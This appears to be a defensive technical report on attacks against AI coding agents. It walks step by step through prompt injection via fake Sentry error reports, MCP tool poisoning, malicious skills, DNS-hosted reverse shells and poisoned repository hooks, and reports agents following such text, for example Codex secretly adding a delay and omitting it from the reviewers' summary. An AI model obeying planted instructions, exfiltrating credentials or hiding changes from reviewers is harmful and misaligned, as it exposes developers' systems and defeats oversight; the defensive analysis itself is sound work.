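# Defences shared across attacks on AI agents with system access

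## How an agent acts on a computer and what it trusts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until the task is finished. The agents discussed here have access to a computer, where they run shell commands (typed instructions for operating the machine), edit files and call outside services. The best-known examples are coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates this kind of assistant to 2024. Earlier assistants completed lines of code inside an editor, from 2020, and answered questions in a chat window, from 2022. A bad suggestion from these earlier assistants did nothing until a person accepted it and ran it, whereas an agent can run it without help.

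Attackers reach an agent through the content it reads, the add-ons its user installs, and files planted where it works. Some defences work against only one of these routes, and others work against more than one. Knowing how an agent carries out a user's request helps explain why.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer opens a project and types "fix the failing test". The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. An ordinary program called the harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, builds the model's input, runs its actions and enforces rules.

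The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it responds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order OpenAI's harness uses. The context starts with general instructions and a list of the tools the model may use, followed by the file and network limits in force, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. The sentence the developer typed comes last.

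The model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness carries out. Here the first tool call will probably name the shell tool and the command that runs the project's tests. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the context and sends the full context back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks this task into six steps: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

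Each new prompt contains the previous one in full, as Bolin explains, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. So a sentence that arrived in an error message at step two is still in the model's context when it edits files at step five. When the context approaches its maximum length, the harness compacts it by replacing the conversation with a summary. But according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code then reloads most of the material from the start of the session and re-reads up to five recently modified files.

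The first step also ran code that the model may not have read, because the project's files determined what the model's chosen command did. In a JavaScript project, for instance, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file specifies.

### What enters the context

By the time the agent has fixed the test, its context holds text from many authors, and the user may have seen little of it. In Anthropic's example session, the system prompt alone takes up 4,200 tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words) and never appears on the user's screen.

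| What enters | When it enters | Who can write it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Start of session | The harness's maker |
| User's message | Each turn | The user |
| Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Start of session, with more as the agent works in subfolders | Anyone who can change the project |
| Saved memory | Start of session | The agent, in earlier sessions |
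| Tool names and descriptions | Start of session, or when the model needs a tool | The harness's maker and the authors of added tools |
| Skills (instructions for a kind of task) | Description at the start, full text on use | The skill's author |
| File contents | When the agent opens a file | Anyone who can change the file |
| Web pages | When the agent fetches a page | The page's owner, and often its commenters |
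| Command output | After each command | Anyone whose code or data the command touches |

Project instruction files look official and enter an agent's context before the developer types anything. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes AGENTS.md as a README for agents, containing build commands, coding conventions and "do-not rules", and Codex loads it automatically. This is convenient when the developer's own team wrote the file, but if the developer has just downloaded a stranger's project, the stranger wrote that part of the context.

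The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, but Codex attaches a role to each item to indicate how much weight its content should have. Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Whether the model gives the content that weight depends on its training, and no separate mechanism checks that it does.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with attacks on databases. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms, and insecure websites executed them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's entry to the database in a slot that the engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far,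 whether they come from the user or a web page. Training a model to favour real instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make.

The attack that exploits this is indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent reads while doing its user's task. David C prefers to treat it as a confused-deputy problem, in which someone without privileges gets a privileged program to misuse its privileges. Classic confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix them, so he advises limiting what a confused model can do. His judgement is about current models and could be wrong, but a designer who accepts it loses little if it is.

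Maloyan and Namiot list four trust boundaries that an agent should keep. The user's instructions should outrank outside content, tool responses should count as untrusted data, one tool should not steer another, and past sessions should not affect the security of the current one. The context described above makes all four harder to enforce, because text from every tool sits together and saved memory carries over between sessions. They report that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one boundary adequately. Their paper synthesises earlier studies without replicating them, so the exact percentage deserves less weight than the list of boundaries.

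### What a command inherits from the user

How much harm a confused model can do depends on what its commands are allowed to do. On an ordinary computer, permissions belong to the user's account, and the operating system does not distinguish between a command the user typed and one a model picked. NVIDIA starts from the fact that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*.

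Unless something restricts it, a process that the agent starts can read every file the user can read. On a developer's machine, these files often include the keys in the `~/.ssh` folder, which give access to other computers, and `.env` files, which hold projects' access tokens for outside services. The process also receives a copy of the user's environment variables, which are named values that a shell passes to each program it starts. Many developers store passwords and tokens in them. The process can send whatever it has read over the network.

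A stolen or misused token extends the damage beyond the machine to a cloud account or a company database, where recovery is also harder. Claude Code snapshots files before editing them so that the user can restore them, but Anthropic notes that these snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems.

Harnesses differ in how much they limit what an agent inherits from the user. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Codex*, the agent has no network access by default and, on a local machine, can typically touch only the current project folder. Claude Code has built-in limits on shell commands that the user can switch on. These confine writing to the working folder, but the default described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* leaves nearly the whole computer readable. A third-party guide, *Claude Code Sandboxing*, adds that commands under those limits still inherit all the user's environment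 variables, including tokens, unless the user configures it otherwise. Codex has a dedicated setting for this. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) explains that a command can start with all the user's variables, a minimal set or none, and that a further filter can remove keys, secrets and tokens. Two agents that both advertise a sandbox may therefore expose quite different things to the same test command.

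### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

An extension is a skill, plugin or MCP server that a user adds to an agent to widen its abilities. Each can contain text for the model, programs, or both, so a defence against hostile text may not stop a hostile program.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task, such as publishing a new release. Anthropic explains in *Extend Claude Code* that the model normally sees only a skill's description at first. The full instructions load when the user calls the skill by name or the model matches the description to the task. The model interprets these instructions and may apply them differently each time. NVIDIA warns that the scripts, which are programs, can run as soon as the agent calls the skill.

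MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is the common standard agents use to discover and call tools offered by outside servers. An MCP server might query a database, post to Slack or control a browser. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server publishes each tool's name, input format and description, the agent picks a tool and sends a structured request, and the server executes it and returns the result. In the traditional design, all the descriptions and results go into the model's context. Claude Code loads only tool names and the server's general instructions until the model needs a particular tool. A server can also change its list of tools during a session, as Bolin mentions, so the descriptions a user checked at installation may not be the ones the model later reads.

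An MCP server is a program as well as a source of text. When it runs on the user's machine, its configuration includes the shell command that starts it, and the harness can run that command before the model makes any choice.

In a newer variant of MCP, the model writes one program that calls several tools inside a separate environment, and only the final result enters the context. Felendler and colleagues compared this variant with the older design on ten servers and found that it used fewer tokens and finished faster. But keeping text out of the context does not make that text safe, because tool outputs and error messages can now influence the code that runs. The researchers identified sixteen classes of attack on the newer design.

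A plugin is a package that can bundle skills, MCP servers and other parts, including hooks. A hook is an action, often a shell command, that the harness runs whenever a specified event occurs, such as a file edit. The model does not decide whether the hook runs. Someone who installs a plugin for one useful skill may therefore also be installing programs that run automatically.

This split between text and programs separates two kinds of attack. A model-mediated attack causes harm only if the model chooses a certain action. Tool poisoning, which places hostile instructions in a tool's description, and indirect prompt injection are both model-mediated. In direct execution, attacker code runs without any choice by the model, for example when the user installs a package or a hook fires. A planted environment is harder to classify. It consists of files or packages arranged so that an ordinary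 command by the agent runs the attacker's code. The model chooses the command, but a careful model with no hostile instructions in its context would choose it too.

Extensions can also run outside the limits that apply to the agent's own commands. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that MCP tools must enforce their own guardrails. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not constrain MCP servers or command hooks, which run on the user's machine. To confine them, the user has to run the entire harness inside a sandbox, a container or a virtual machine.

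### Four points where a defence can act

The earliest chance to stop an attack comes before the user installs an extension. Someone can read its instructions, scan its code and pin its version so that it does not change later. This vetting can catch hostile text and hostile programs in the extension, but not in web pages that the agent opens afterwards.

The second point is the moment content enters the context. Input isolation is any method that keeps untrusted content from acting as instructions to the model, whether by marking it, filtering it or withholding it from the model that chooses the actions. Researchers usually score these methods by attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal in a given test. A low rate is stronger evidence if the test used an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the specific defence, because a real attacker can study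 the defence too.

A permission gate decides whether an action the model has requested may run. The decision can be made by a rule, a person or a classifier. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve file edits and shell commands, while in auto mode a classifier makes most of these decisions. A rule written in CLAUDE.md is only a request to the model, so it does not count as a gate. In Anthropic's example, the instruction never to edit `.env` is enforced only when a hook blocks the edit.

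A gate can judge only the action as proposed. Users can pre-approve commands they trust, such as Anthropic's example of `npm test`, but the command's name does not indicate what the script behind it does. NVIDIA notes more generally that once a command starts another process, the harness cannot see or control what that process does.

The last point at which a defence can act is therefore while the action runs. A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, on what a process can read, write and reach. Egress control, often part of a sandbox, restricts which network destinations the process may contact. Processes started by a sandboxed command inherit its limits, so a script buried inside `npm test` cannot escape them by launching another program. But the limits must still let the agent do its job. An agent fixing a failing test needs write access to the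 project, so the sandbox will allow harmful edits there as well as good ones.

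## How the attacks work

An attack follows a path from something the attacker controls to the harm, and that path determines which of these four points can stop it. The path may start with an error report, a tool description, a script inside a skill or an entire project. The harm varies much less. In most of the cases below, either the attacker's program runs under the developer's account or the developer's passwords and tokens leave the machine.

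### Indirect prompt injection

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with formalising indirect prompt injection in 2023, before coding agents existed. Greshake's group showed that text an application retrieves from outside sources can override the developer's instructions to the model.

The attacker needs a place to write something that an agent will later read. NVIDIA lists code repositories, proposed changes to them, their histories, project instruction files and the responses of MCP servers. The attacker does not need a password or a flaw in the operating system. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on shared supercomputers, gives the example of a user who asks an agent why a job in one project failed. A poisoned log leads the agent to read a second project, which the user is also allowed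 to open. The computer's records show only permitted activity by that user. The agent has exceeded its task but not the account's permissions, and ordinary access controls usually contain no description of the task.

Whether a text is an attack depends on its context as well as its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the agent should report the sentence without obeying it, but if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. The paper therefore classifies each injection together with the user's task and the system's policy on which sources to trust.

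A case from June 2026 runs through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications so that developers can fix them. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) presents the attack under the name "agentjacking". Tenet specialises in the security of AI agents, and it both designed the attack and measured it. The attack has five steps, which Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes:

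1. The attacker copies a website's Sentry key, called a DSN, from the JavaScript that the site sends to every visitor. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish, because it lets the holder submit reports but not read them.
2. The attacker uses the key to submit a false error report. Its message contains formatted text that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error, including a command to run.
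3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, and the false report enters its context.
4. The model takes the command for a diagnostic step and requests it through the shell tool.
5. The command runs with the developer's full privileges.

According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the command in Tenet's version downloaded and ran a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Tenet had published this package itself to confirm that the attack worked. Tenet writes that an attacker could use a malicious package to reach environment variables, cloud keys, git credentials and the addresses of private repositories. Sentry's MCP server only delivered text. Doing damage also required the shell, a second tool that the developer had given the agent for other reasons.

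Placing the injection in an error report may have helped the Sentry attack. *VATS* (2026) notes that error messages carry "implicit authority" because an agent has to interpret them and correct itself when a tool fails, and hypothesises that this makes an injection more effective in an error message than in ordinary content. The Sentry case is consistent with that hypothesis but does not test it.

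Tenet reports an 85% success rate. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, this came from controlled tests on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), and the agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Neither The Next Web nor Infosecurity Magazine gives the number of attempts, the model versions or the permission settings. Permission settings could matter a great deal, because an agent that must ask before each shell command would have shown this one to the developer first.

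Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those with a valid key through which it could inject reports. For a break-in, someone at the organisation would also have to connect an agent to Sentry, ask it about errors and let it run commands. Tenet writes that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled testing, while Hackread makes the considerably stronger claim that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the test package.

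Tenet argues that security tools miss the attack because every action in it is authorised, and that only defences in the agent's runtime can catch it. The first claim is plausible for tools that look for unauthorised behaviour. But the chain includes a shell command nobody asked for and a connection to the attacker's server, and permission gates and egress control can act on those. Tenet also has a commercial interest in its conclusion.

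Sentry could do little to fix the problem because it accepts, by design, reports from anyone with the public key. According to The Next Web, it acknowledged Tenet's report of 3 June but declined to fix the problem at its root, calling it "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one string from the demonstration, which an attacker could avoid by rewording the report.

### Tool poisoning

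The Sentry attacker wrote into a service the developer already used. An attacker can instead publish an MCP server with hostile tool descriptions and wait for developers to install it. Shaikh and Montaruli trace this technique, called tool poisoning, to the security company Invariant Labs. In April 2025, the company showed that hidden instructions in tool descriptions could make Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Desktop send private data to an attacker.

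In MCP, a tool's description is free text of any length, and the protocol does not mark it as safe or unsafe. The harness typically copies it into the context unchanged. An attacker can write into this description, into the descriptions of individual inputs, which the model uses when it fills in a call, and into the tool's responses, which arrive after the call.

An attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. In one of Shaikh and Montaruli's most effective designs, the tool's description contains an instruction to use a different, legitimate tool to send a file of secrets to the attacker's address before answering the user, supposedly for compliance logging. They also cite Li and colleagues, who automated attacks in which the model never calls the poisoned tool and reached a success rate of 84.2%.

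Earlier studies had mostly measured how often a model produced the call the attacker wanted. Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software company Dynatrace, tested whether the call ran, and whether the outcome depended on the model or the software around it. Their paper, written for a security workshop in November 2026, covers eleven frameworks (libraries for building agents) and, as a baseline, OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. They tested these twelve setups with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, and 9,215 of the 9,720 combinations gave a valid result.

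Each test gave the agent a harmless request and two MCP servers. A legitimate server provided five tools for handling files and sending web requests, and a malicious one supplied the poisoned description. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received, so the researchers could tell attempted thefts from completed ones.

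The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the valid runs (22.9%). These successes varied in severity. In 255 runs, the secret reached the attacker's web server. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. The remaining 1,371 were counted as successes based on a tool call alone, and 290 of those calls only read the secret file.

Counting only the runs with confirmed network contact would give a rate of about 8%, which is probably too low. In 1,067 runs, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker would control that server and so receive whatever the call contained.

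The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. These are the rates for half of the models:

| Model | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that the main cause is how much each company invests in training its models to resist. The Claude models fit this explanation, since the newer ones resist much better than the older ones. DeepSeek's two models fit it less well, because their rates differ by a factor of twelve even though they come from the same company. A model that is bad at calling tools would also have a low rate and look safe on this test, because the attack needs a completed tool call.

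Recognising an attack did not always stop it from succeeding. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and still sent the data.

None of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the twelve setups, and the three exceptions had mechanical causes. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, but the model still requested it, so the researchers warn against treating AG2 as a hardened choice. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, 34.4%. These rates are averages that hide some variation. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate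 differed by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar setups.

Visible instructions worked better than hidden ones. Plain instructions in a tool's description succeeded in 29.2% of runs outside AG2. Chinese or German text that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0%. Instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 attempts. A user who read the descriptions of the installed tools would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the attacks that work, if they could read the language.

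The study tested every model on the same 45 scenarios, many based on published techniques, so the low rates for the newest Claude models are weak evidence of how they would fare against an adaptive attack. It also tested libraries for building agents, so the results may not hold for finished products such as Claude Code or Codex, whose makers may add their own checks.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all. As in the dispute over Sentry, the company that delivers the text does not consider itself responsible for what a model does with it.

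### Skills that bring programs

A skill's instructions are also text, but it is more reasonable for a harness to treat them as legitimate, because the user added the skill for the agent to follow. An attacker can exploit this to get a program running. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners built to stop* describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed more than 300 malicious skills on a single marketplace. Their instructions directed the agent to download and run a program, and presented this as a routine setup step. The program then collected browser credentials, saved passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

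Unlike the Sentry demonstration, ClawHavoc was a real campaign. The figure of 300 refers to skills, not to the machines they infected. The attacker publishes a skill with an attractive purpose, and a user installs it. When the agent uses the skill, it runs the supposed setup step, and ordinary malware then does the stealing. The model only has to accept the setup step, so the attack works even if the model would refuse to steal anything itself.

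*AgentSpy* (2026) tests how often an agent accepts such a step, using tasks from Skill-Inject, a collection of attacks delivered through skills. In 25 runs, the skill's instructions directed the agent to a malicious script in the skill's own folder, and the agent ran the script in 18 of them. It never did so in 25 control runs. The test is too small to establish a general rate, but it suggests that attacks designed like ClawHavoc don't need to be especially sophisticated to work.

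ClawHavoc was still a model-mediated attack, since an agent that refused the setup step would have prevented the theft. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows how a skill can remove that dependence on the model. Its example is Clawsights, a skill Datadog found in public circulation. Clawsights offers Claude Code users a leaderboard for comparing their usage statistics. Its instructions have the agent fetch the user's GitHub access token and upload it with the usage report.

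Datadog changed the upload address to one it controlled and ran the skill in Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6. The model identified the attempted theft and refused. In later tests with the newer Opus 4.7, Claude Code consistently ran the modified skill without identifying the theft. Datadog cautions that these results describe its own test runs and don't guarantee how any model version will behave.

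Datadog then moved the theft to a step that runs before the model reads the skill, so the model could not stop it by refusing. A Claude Code feature called dynamic context lets a skill's author include shell commands in the skill's text, for instance to insert the latest code changes into a skill that summarises them. The harness runs each command while preparing the skill and replaces it with its output, so the model receives only the finished text.

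In Datadog's altered version of Clawsights, one such command saved the GitHub token to a file and another uploaded it. The skill included a line at the top requesting that Claude Code approve all shell commands in advance while the skill was active. The token had already been uploaded when the model received the skill. The model then produced a message that it would not execute the skill, and a user who read it would reasonably conclude that nothing had happened.

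Commands in a skill file can run before the model receives the skill's instructions. This is direct execution, although the model may still have chosen the skill based on its short description. Training the model to recognise malicious instructions does not stop these commands. Organisations can turn the feature off for most skills in Claude Code's managed settings, and a person can find the commands by reading the skill file before using it.

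### Planted environments

A careful reader could find signs of the attack in a skill like Clawsights. In June 2026, however, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for investigating security flaws, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code in which the agent encounters no hostile text while taking the steps a sensible developer would take.

The attacker controls a code repository and one TXT record in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. A domain's owner can put any text in a TXT record. The developer downloads the repository and asks the agent to get it running. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a README, the file that introduces a project, with normal-looking setup instructions that the agent follows. The instructions involve a Python package that the attacker has built to fail on first use, with an error message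 that names an initialisation command. The agent runs the command to recover from the error.

That command starts a shell script, which fetches the text of the attacker's DNS record and executes it. In the demonstration, the record contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's machine and lets the attacker run commands on the developer's. The attacker then had the developer's privileges, including access to credentials and local configuration files.

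A filter, or the model itself, would find little sign of an attack in the text the agent reads on this path. The setup notes describe an ordinary installation. The error message resembles those of many legitimate packages, which fail if used before they are initialised and give the command that fixes the problem. The command here belongs to the project the developer asked the agent to set up, and its name suggests only initialisation. None of these texts mentions credentials, an outside address or secrecy, and none contradicts the user's request. The hostile commands are in the DNS record, which the agent never reads. 0DIN's researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, described the reverse shell as "three indirection steps away" from anything Claude Code evaluated.

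The hostile commands are stored outside the repository, but the script that fetches and executes them is inside it, so SecurityWeek slightly overstates the case when it reports that the repository contains no malicious instructions or code. A reviewer who opened the script could see that it would run whatever the record contained, which should be worrying but would not prove an attack. The attacker can change the record at any time, so it could hold a harmless setting during a review and a reverse shell the next day. The record's contents are also encoded, which keeps the recognisable text of a reverse shell off the disk and out of the network traffic, where scanners look for it.

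Mozilla classes this as indirect prompt injection. Like the Sentry attack, it uses an error message that recommends a command. A stranger who submits a false report to Sentry has no right to tell the developer what to run, but a project's setup notes can legitimately recommend commands if the developer has asked the agent to set up the project. Chang and colleagues' example applies here, because the user has in effect asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The mistake, if there was one, was the developer's earlier decision to run a stranger's project with full access to the machine.

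0DIN advises developers to treat setup instructions and scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever the agent suggests. It also wants agents to show what a command will execute, not just the command itself. To do that in this case, the agent would have had to read the script that the command runs and then look up the DNS record, which could change afterwards.

### Files that arrive as configuration

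The 0DIN repository relied on the agent running the project's code. A repository can also contain files that the harness loads as its own configuration. These files arrive with a stranger's project, as in a planted environment, and once loaded they can act as instructions to the model, as programs, or as both.

The simplest route is through project instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. An attacker who can write one does not need to disguise a command as an error message, because the file is meant to direct the agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that agents treat these files as trusted context by design. Chang and colleagues point out that restrictions on untrusted content may not apply to an attack that comes through a trusted source. They describe a similar problem with saved memory, where a malicious rule from an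 untrusted document can return in a later session as trusted guidance.

Skills can arrive in the same way. According to Datadog Security Labs, Claude Code loads skills from a folder inside the project once the user has agreed to trust that project, and discovers others in subfolders as the agent works there. In a large repository with many packages, one package can therefore bring its own skills even if the top level looks clean. A developer who has never visited a skill marketplace can end up with a malicious skill, including one that uses dynamic context.

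Settings files can also contain hooks, which run commands automatically. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes malicious software that adds six files to a repository. One contains the harmful program, and the other five start it from different developer tools. The files for Claude Code and for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, define a hook that runs a shell command as soon as an agent session opens in the project, before the model has received a request or made a choice. Another of the six is a rules file for Cursor.

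An attack can also start by running code and then use text to instruct the agent. NVIDIA's security testers gave Codex a simple project containing a malicious library they had built for the programming language Go. When the library ran during setup, it checked for an environment variable that indicates Codex. It found the variable and wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of the summary for code reviewers. Codex followed the instructions. The first step, writing the file, was direct execution, and the second, changing the program and the summary, was model-mediated. Both steps worked even though the testers had turned off the agent's internet access.

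OpenAI acknowledged NVIDIA's report but concluded that the attack adds little risk beyond that of a compromised library. This conclusion has some merit because the library's code was already running on the machine and would normally also run inside the finished program, where it could cause a delay without an agent's help. But the attack makes the delay part of the project's own code, so removing the library does not remove it, and a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary has no reason to look for it.

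## What the attacks have in common and where their threat models diverge

A defence that stops one of these attacks can be useless against another that does the same damage. Whether it works against both depends on their threat models, which describe what the attacker controls, what they cannot do, and what the attack needs to succeed. The table compares the attacks on six questions.

| Attack | What must the attacker control? | Did the user accept the source? | Does harm need a choice by the model? | When could a check first see it? | With whose privileges does it run? | Does it persist? |
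| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect prompt injection | Some text the agent will read | Usually not | Yes | When the text enters the context | The user's, through the agent's tools | Only if it changes memory, files or settings |
| Tool poisoning | An MCP server's descriptions or responses | Yes, at installation | Yes | Before installation, unless the text changes later | The user's, through the agent's tools | While the server stays connected |
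| Hostile instructions in a skill | The skill's text | Yes, at installation | Yes | Before installation | The user's, through the agent's tools | Until the user removes the skill |
| Extension code that runs automatically | A hook, a server program or a command inside a skill | Yes, at installation | No | Before installation | The user's, often outside the agent's sandbox | Its effects can outlast the extension |
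| Planted environment | A repository or package | Yes, by asking the agent to work with it | Only the choice of an ordinary command | Before the command runs, though the hostile part may arrive later | The user's, within any sandbox around the command | Its effects can outlast the session |
| Hostile project configuration | Files in a repository | Only by trusting the project | Yes for instructions, no for hooks | Before the agent opens the project | The user's | In every session in that project |

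The attacks differ least in privileges. All of them end up using the user's account, so stricter controls on who may log in would not help. They differ more in the other columns, and those differences determine which defences apply.

### What the attacker has to control

Maloyan and Namiot sort attackers into three levels. A content injector can post issues, proposed changes and code comments, or publish web pages, but cannot get into private repositories or systems that require a login. A tool publisher can also publish MCP servers, skills and other extensions, perhaps on an official marketplace. A network attacker can do all of this and also intercept an agent's traffic or redirect it by manipulating DNS. Maloyan and Namiot assume that no attacker can change the system prompt, intercept the channel between user and agent, or reach more of the user's machine than the agent exposes.

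The Sentry attack needed only a content injector, because anyone with the public key could submit a report. ClawHavoc needed a tool publisher. The 0DIN attack used DNS, but the attacker only edited a record for their own domain, which requires no control over anyone else's traffic, so a content injector could carry it out and get a reverse shell on the developer's machine. The levels rank attackers by what they can do at the start, which is a poor guide to the damage they can cause.

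They also don't fit attacks on existing repositories perfectly. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of repository poisoning, assumes an attacker who can change any file in the target repository, through a proposed change or by taking over a contributor's account. Someone with a stolen account has more access than a content injector, but has not published a tool or interfered with the network. The assumed attacker does not know what the developer will ask for, which skills or rules the agent will have, or how the developer's machine is set up. The attack also has to work before someone finds the change.

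Attackers may lose little by not knowing what a developer will ask an agent to do. *Trojan Horse* (2026) describes a system that takes a harmless repository and a legitimate task, and automatically produces a poisoned version of the repository whose attack triggers when an agent performs that task. The researchers collected 136 repositories in nine programming languages and had a language model write realistic tasks based on each repository's code, issues and past changes. If a repository is public, an attacker can read the same material and guess what developers are likely to request.

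### Consent and the model's choice

The user has accepted an installed skill's instructions but not the text of a false Sentry report. A defence that distrusts only outside text can therefore help against the report but miss the skill. Consent can also go out of date, as when an MCP server changes its behaviour after the user has approved it, which Maloyan and Namiot call a "rug pull".

They also describe an attack that combines a source the user accepted with one the user did not. The user installs a code-review skill that can read files and run shell commands. A rules file in the repository under review then instructs the agent to load the project's secrets into the shell before starting. The skill's permissions allow this because they specify which types of tool it can use, but not which files those tools can open. A scan of the skill alone would find little wrong, since the hostile instruction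 is in the repository.

A model that refused every hostile instruction would still not stop most planted environments. *MOSAIC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested versions in which no single command looks dangerous. In one example, a repository's README includes a routine setup instruction to configure Git, the version-control program, to use hooks from a folder in the project. When the agent later saves its work as a commit, Git runs a hook from that folder, which contains the attacker's command. Git keeps the setting on disk, so the attack works however much time passes between the two commands.

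The researchers describe a session as a sequence of commands, c₁ to cₙ, that share files, settings and environment variables. Pᵢ is everything that command cᵢ writes, and Qᵢ is everything it reads or acts on. A later command cⱼ depends on an earlier command cᵢ when

i < j and Pᵢ ∩ Qⱼ ≠ ∅

The later command uses something the earlier one wrote, which in the example is the Git setting. A sequence counts as an attack if each command looks appropriate for the user's task, the whole sequence gives the attacker something outside that task, and no command would do so alone.

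Wu and colleagues ran 2,525 trials on five coding agents with five models, and the attacks succeeded 96.59% of the time. Comparable attacks that relied on hostile instructions succeeded at most 2.18% of the time. None of the five deployed defences they tested blocked the command sequences. They built the attacks from published vulnerabilities and demonstrations, so the success rate applies to carefully constructed cases and is weak evidence of how often real attackers succeed. Still, the results suggest that agents that resist hostile text well may have almost no resistance to a hostile project. In the Git example, checking each command would miss the attack, but a person who opened the hook file could find it.

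### The same few endings

Most of the attacks end by reading secrets, sending data out, running code, or changing settings so that the attacker keeps access. *Trojan Horse* lists similar goals for its poisoned repositories: stealing sensitive information, destroying files, replacing security-sensitive values with the attacker's, and installing a lasting backdoor.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a defence in which a classifier blocks risky actions. Its default rules cover sending internal data outside, searching for usable credentials, running code from external repositories, installing SSH keys for later access, and changing the agent's own permissions, among other actions. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch an agent's mistakes and excesses, but the rules also cover much of what attackers want to do. This overlap is a good reason to expect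 that one defence can work against several kinds of attack.

Changes to an agent's settings can make later attacks easier. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that let an attacker turn off its requests for approval. The attacker put an instruction in an issue or code comment that the developer asked Copilot to analyse. Copilot then wrote a setting that approved all future tool calls automatically. The edit stole nothing, but it meant any later injection could run commands without the user seeing a prompt. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly.

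Persistence also complicates clean-up, because closing the session and deleting the malicious text may not undo the changes an attack has made. Deleting the malicious issue, for example, would not have restored Copilot's approval prompts. Other attacks leave false guidance in the agent's saved memory, or add scheduled jobs and startup scripts that run without the agent.

Some attacks end in harmful code changes that look like ordinary work. NVIDIA's malicious library got Codex to add a delay to a program, which took only an edit inside the project. Replacing a security-sensitive value can be just as small an edit. A rule against reading secrets or contacting unknown addresses would not catch either change, so someone has to review the code itself.

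### The confused deputy and the Trojan horse

David C compares prompt injection to the problem described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in the same folder as its billing records. The compiler collected statistics about its use, so the company gave it permission to write in that folder. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

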